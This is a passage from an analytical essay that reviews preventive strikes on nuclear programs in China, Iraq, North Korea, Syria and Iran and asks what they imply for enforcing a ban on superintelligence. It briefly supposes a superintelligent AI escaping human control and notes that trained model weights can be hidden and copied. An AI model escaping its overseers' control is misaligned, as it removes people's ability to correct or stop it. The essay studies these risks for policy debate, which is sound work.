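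Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He expected China to be cautious with a small arsenal, because the United States could destroy that arsenal and much of China. Bombing would probably delay China by only a few years, and analysts couldn't be sure they had found all the important sites. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They were still willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador was not interested.

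China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but debris from the explosion showed that China had used uranium. Bombing the plant where they thought China was making plutonium would therefore not have prevented the test.

During its 1969 border crisis with China, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear facilities. In August, a Soviet diplomat, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. American officials signaled that they would not support one. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously intended to attack.

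Chinese leaders took the hints seriously enough to return to border talks, and in October they left Beijing and put their forces on alert. But they did not slow their nuclear program. In late September, shortly before the talks began, China carried out its first underground test and exploded a three-megaton hydrogen bomb.

### Iraq's Osirak reactor

In the late 1970s, France was building Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, near Baghdad. Israel protested to France and probably tried sabotage as well. In April 1979, an explosion damaged reactor parts in a French warehouse, and in June 1980 an Egyptian scientist who worked for Iraq was murdered in his Paris hotel room. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it began operating. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer, and the UN Security Council condemned it unanimously.

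Yudkowsky cites the raid as a conventional strike that kept Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, reached a very different conclusion in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), using Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists from the program. She found that before the raid Iraq was drifting toward the ability to build nuclear weapons, but Saddam Hussein had not organized or funded a serious effort to do so. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it.

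After the raid, Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a secret uranium enrichment program that had far more money and staff than before. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to make the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned. Foreign intelligence agencies weren't looking for such an old technique. By 1990, Iraq may have been within a few years of a bomb. It failed to get one because it invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, and UN inspectors then found and dismantled the program.

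The raid removed one possible route to a bomb, and Hussein might have eventually started a secret program even without it. But Yudkowsky credits the raid with what the 1991 war and the inspectors did. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, an enforcer that bombed a data center might lead the people behind a visible, half-hearted project to continue it in secret with more determination.

### North Korea

In May 1994, North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The United States prepared to seek UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as a declaration of war. The Pentagon drew up plans to destroy the reactor and the nearby plutonium plant with conventional weapons. William Perry, the defense secretary, was confident that the strike would work but feared that it would start a general war. North Korea had thousands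 of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul, and American commanders expected hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first months.

Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and got Kim Il Sung to agree to a freeze. Under the deal the United States and North Korea signed that October, North Korea stopped making plutonium in return for fuel oil and a promise of two safer reactors. It's hard to say how much the threat contributed, because the threat and the offer came together. The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

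Later American threats have not reversed North Korea's nuclear program. In 2017, President Trump promised "fire and fury" if North Korea kept threatening the United States. North Korea tested its largest bomb less than a month later. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. Only the 1994 bargain is known to have interrupted the program for long.

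### Syria

Syria spent several years secretly building a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help. In 2007, Israel showed the evidence to the United States and asked it to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but not that Syria had a weapons program, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it. Israel bombed it on 6 September without public warning.

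Israel said nothing about the raid for more than ten years. Its leaders expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Syria claimed the building had been an ordinary military site, bulldozed what was left of it and did not retaliate. No evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt the reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult.

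This is the most successful of the preventive strikes, but an enforcer could not easily copy it. Secrecy made it easier for Assad not to retaliate, but the enforcer of a ban needs other states to know that it punishes violations. The MIRI draft would require an attacker to publish its reasons, and a violator might then feel obliged to retaliate.

### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

American and Israeli leaders threatened for years to bomb Iran's nuclear program. Iran evidently took the threats seriously, because it built an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow, but it kept enriching uranium. It accepted strict limits in 2015, when other governments offered to lift sanctions in return. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 although Iran was complying with it, and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

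In March 2025, Trump threatened to bomb Iran if it did not make a new nuclear deal, and talks began in April. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to a leaked report from the Pentagon's intelligence agency, the attacks had delayed Iran's program by a few months, but the Pentagon later said the delay was about two years.

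The attacks ended most international monitoring. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By the end of June, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran then let inspectors into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones.

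That arrangement lasted about ten weeks. In November, the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for a full accounting of Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching uranium, because the attacks had damaged its plants (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), but nobody outside Iran could check this.

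### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended to advise on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials gave several reasons for the war, including stopping Iran from getting a bomb and changing its government. The aim of changing the government left it little reason to disarm, as in Iraq in 2003.

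Much of the damage to nuclear sites dates from 2025, but the new attacks added to it. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), describes damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need. Satellite images also showed a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor. The reactor contains nuclear fuel, and a direct hit on it could have spread radiation across the Gulf.

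In June the two governments signed a memorandum that committed Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. That month, American intelligence analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026). In November, Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026), although talks continued.

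Trump repeatedly threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. According to *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026), Israel believes that Iran has stored some of its uranium and advanced centrifuges there. In July, Ben-Yishai (2026) explained in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, new stocks of American bunker-busting bombs, and planning accurate to within meters. The threats did not stop the digging. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier point in its history.

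### What remains of Iran's program

By mid-November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working at the time, but that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. In the latest quarter, the agency inspected only Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and has little to do with weapons.

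The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. Bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though that doesn't mean Iran has one, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month, but they have been unable to do so for almost a year and a half.

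The uranium is still a danger without the big enrichment plants because most of the enrichment work is already done. Going from natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the effort needed to reach 90%, measured in the units engineers use. By a rough calculation, 174 of Iran's better centrifuges, a group small enough to hide in a tunnel, could enrich enough of it for one bomb in about a month. Iran would still have to turn it into metal and build a working weapon. In March 2026, Grossi said his agency believed much of the uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. Before the war, satellite images had shown vehicles regularly using the entrance.

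Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while Trump keeps threatening its nuclear sites, although the threats are supposed to make it accept inspections. According to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. This may be an excuse to hide the uranium, but Iran also has reason to fear that inspectors' findings could help someone choose the next targets.

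The attacks have had mixed results as enforcement. Iran has no known working enrichment plant and no known bomb, which years of threats alone had not ensured. However, the enforcers know much less about the program than they did in early June 2025, and some analysts expect Iran to want a bomb more than before. The 2026 war has killed thousands of people and cut off much of the world's oil, and it had cost the American military about $48 billion by November. The war had other aims, so these losses cannot all be attributed to stopping a nuclear program, but they show how destructive and expensive enforcement can become, even against a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

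### When states attack nuclear programs

In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear program of a country without nuclear weapons. They compared these with pairs of countries where neither happened. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies differed widely. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that a state that felt threatened enough would attack even if doing so seriously harmed its other interests.

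This helps explain why the United States worried about China's bomb much more than Britain's. But the study counts serious consideration of an attack along with actual attacks, so it better explains which programs frighten other states than which ones get bombed. Fear of a destructive war did seem to restrain the United States in Korea in 1994. If enforcers of a global ban also attack mostly old enemies, they may overlook a friendly country's superintelligence project, even though its AI could escape control as easily as an enemy's.

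"Known Unknowns" (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, uses game theory to model when the threat of attack stops a state from building a weapon. In the model, a state decides whether to build the weapon, and a stronger rival decides whether to attack before it is finished. The rival's threat is credible only if the finished weapon would hurt it more than a war would. If the threat isn't credible, the state builds the weapon and the rival doesn't attack. If the threat is credible and the rival can see whether the state is building, the state doesn't build and there is no war. Preventive wars occur when the threat is credible but the rival can't see clearly what the state is doing, because the state may try to build in secret and the rival may attack on suspicion.

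A simplified version of the model shows how often such attacks could be mistaken. Suppose the rival can't tell whether the state is building the weapon, an attack would always stop it, a war would do the rival 10 units of harm, and the finished weapon would do it 50. The rival should then attack if it thinks the chance that the state is building exceeds 20%. The state can't settle on never building, because the rival would then never attack and building would be safe, or on always building, because the rival would then always attack. In the stable outcome, the state builds 20% of the time and the rival attacks some of the time, so four in five attacks hit a state that isn't building the weapon. If the weapon would do 500 units of harm, the state builds only 2% of the time, but 98% of attacks are mistakes. Threats therefore deter building more effectively when the technology is more feared,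 but a larger share of the attacks are mistaken, unless the enforcer can see what other states are doing.

Debs and Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that the states that got the bomb were either strong enough to make a preventive war very damaging for the attacker or had a powerful ally to protect them. Weak states without a protector, such as Iraq, did not get it. By this reasoning, a ban on superintelligence would be easiest to enforce against weak, unprotected states, which are also the least likely to build it.

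An enforcer can also pressure its allies without military force, by threatening to end the alliance. In 1975 and 1976, the United States warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would endanger their alliance, and South Korea canceled the purchase. The United States put similar pressure on Taiwan, which closed its largest research reactor in 1988 after a scientist revealed secret weapons work to the CIA. Neither country could easily defend itself without American help, so the threat was believable and easy to carry out. An enforcer of an AI ban could use such pressure on Japan or Britain, but not on Russia.

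### Targets that already had nuclear weapons

None of the countries whose nuclear facilities an enforcer bombed to stop a program had nuclear weapons at the time.

| Target | Did it have nuclear weapons? | Did the enforcer attack? | What happened to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | No | First test in 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | No | No | First test in 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Yes | No | Continued to grow |
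| Iraq, 1981 | No | Yes | Went underground, then ended after the 1991 war |
| North Korea, 1994 | Possibly one or two | No | Frozen until 2002, first test in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Yes | No known revival |
| Iran, 2025–26 | No | Yes | Enrichment plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

All the countries in the table that escaped attack now have the bomb, and none of the attacked countries do. This doesn't establish that attacks work, because enforcers chose targets that couldn't hit back very hard. The Soviet Union had a huge army, China was vast, and North Korea could shell Seoul. An attack on any of them might have led to a major war and still only delayed its program.

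The nearest exception came in February 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then and did not use them. But a few inaccurate missiles in the middle of a war were not a serious attempt to end Israel's program. There is therefore no precedent for destroying a project that a state considers vital when that state can retaliate with nuclear weapons. An enforcer would have to do this if Russia or China built a superintelligence.

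### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

In the nuclear cases, enforcers who failed to prevent a weapon could fall back on deterrence. After the Soviet Union and China got the bomb, the United States turned to deterring them from using it, which has worked so far. Robert Johnson's advice against bombing China depended on that fallback. If the supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right, there may be no fallback, because nobody can deter a system that has escaped human control. Governments that believed this might be much more willing to attack than Truman or Lyndon Johnson was, so a frightened enforcer may go further than the historical record suggests.

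An enforcer may also have less time and information than the nuclear record suggests. Osirak took years to build, and everyone could see it. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised Washington, but American aircraft soon collected radioactive particles that proved it had happened. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute points out that even then some senior officials didn't want to believe it, and that the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave a comparable trace. People may take a while to agree that a system is superintelligent. Governments ran the early nuclear programs, but private companies lead AI development, so an enforcer might threaten a government that knows little more than the enforcer does about what its companies have achieved.

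AI chips are the closest equivalent to bomb-grade uranium, and they may be easier to control because few factories can make the best chips, while many countries can mine uranium. But a determined state can get around controls designed for the usual route, as Iraq did by using an abandoned enrichment method. A violator short of advanced chips might similarly look for ways to use older ones.

Iran's missing uranium had already gone through most of the enrichment process, so whoever holds it can do without most of the plants that produced it. A trained AI model can likewise outlast the data center that trained it, and it is much easier to hide and copy than 440 kilograms of uranium. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that training them took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations respectively, both above the limit their treaty would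 set for new training runs. A future violator could start from either model, and air strikes could not remove that advantage.
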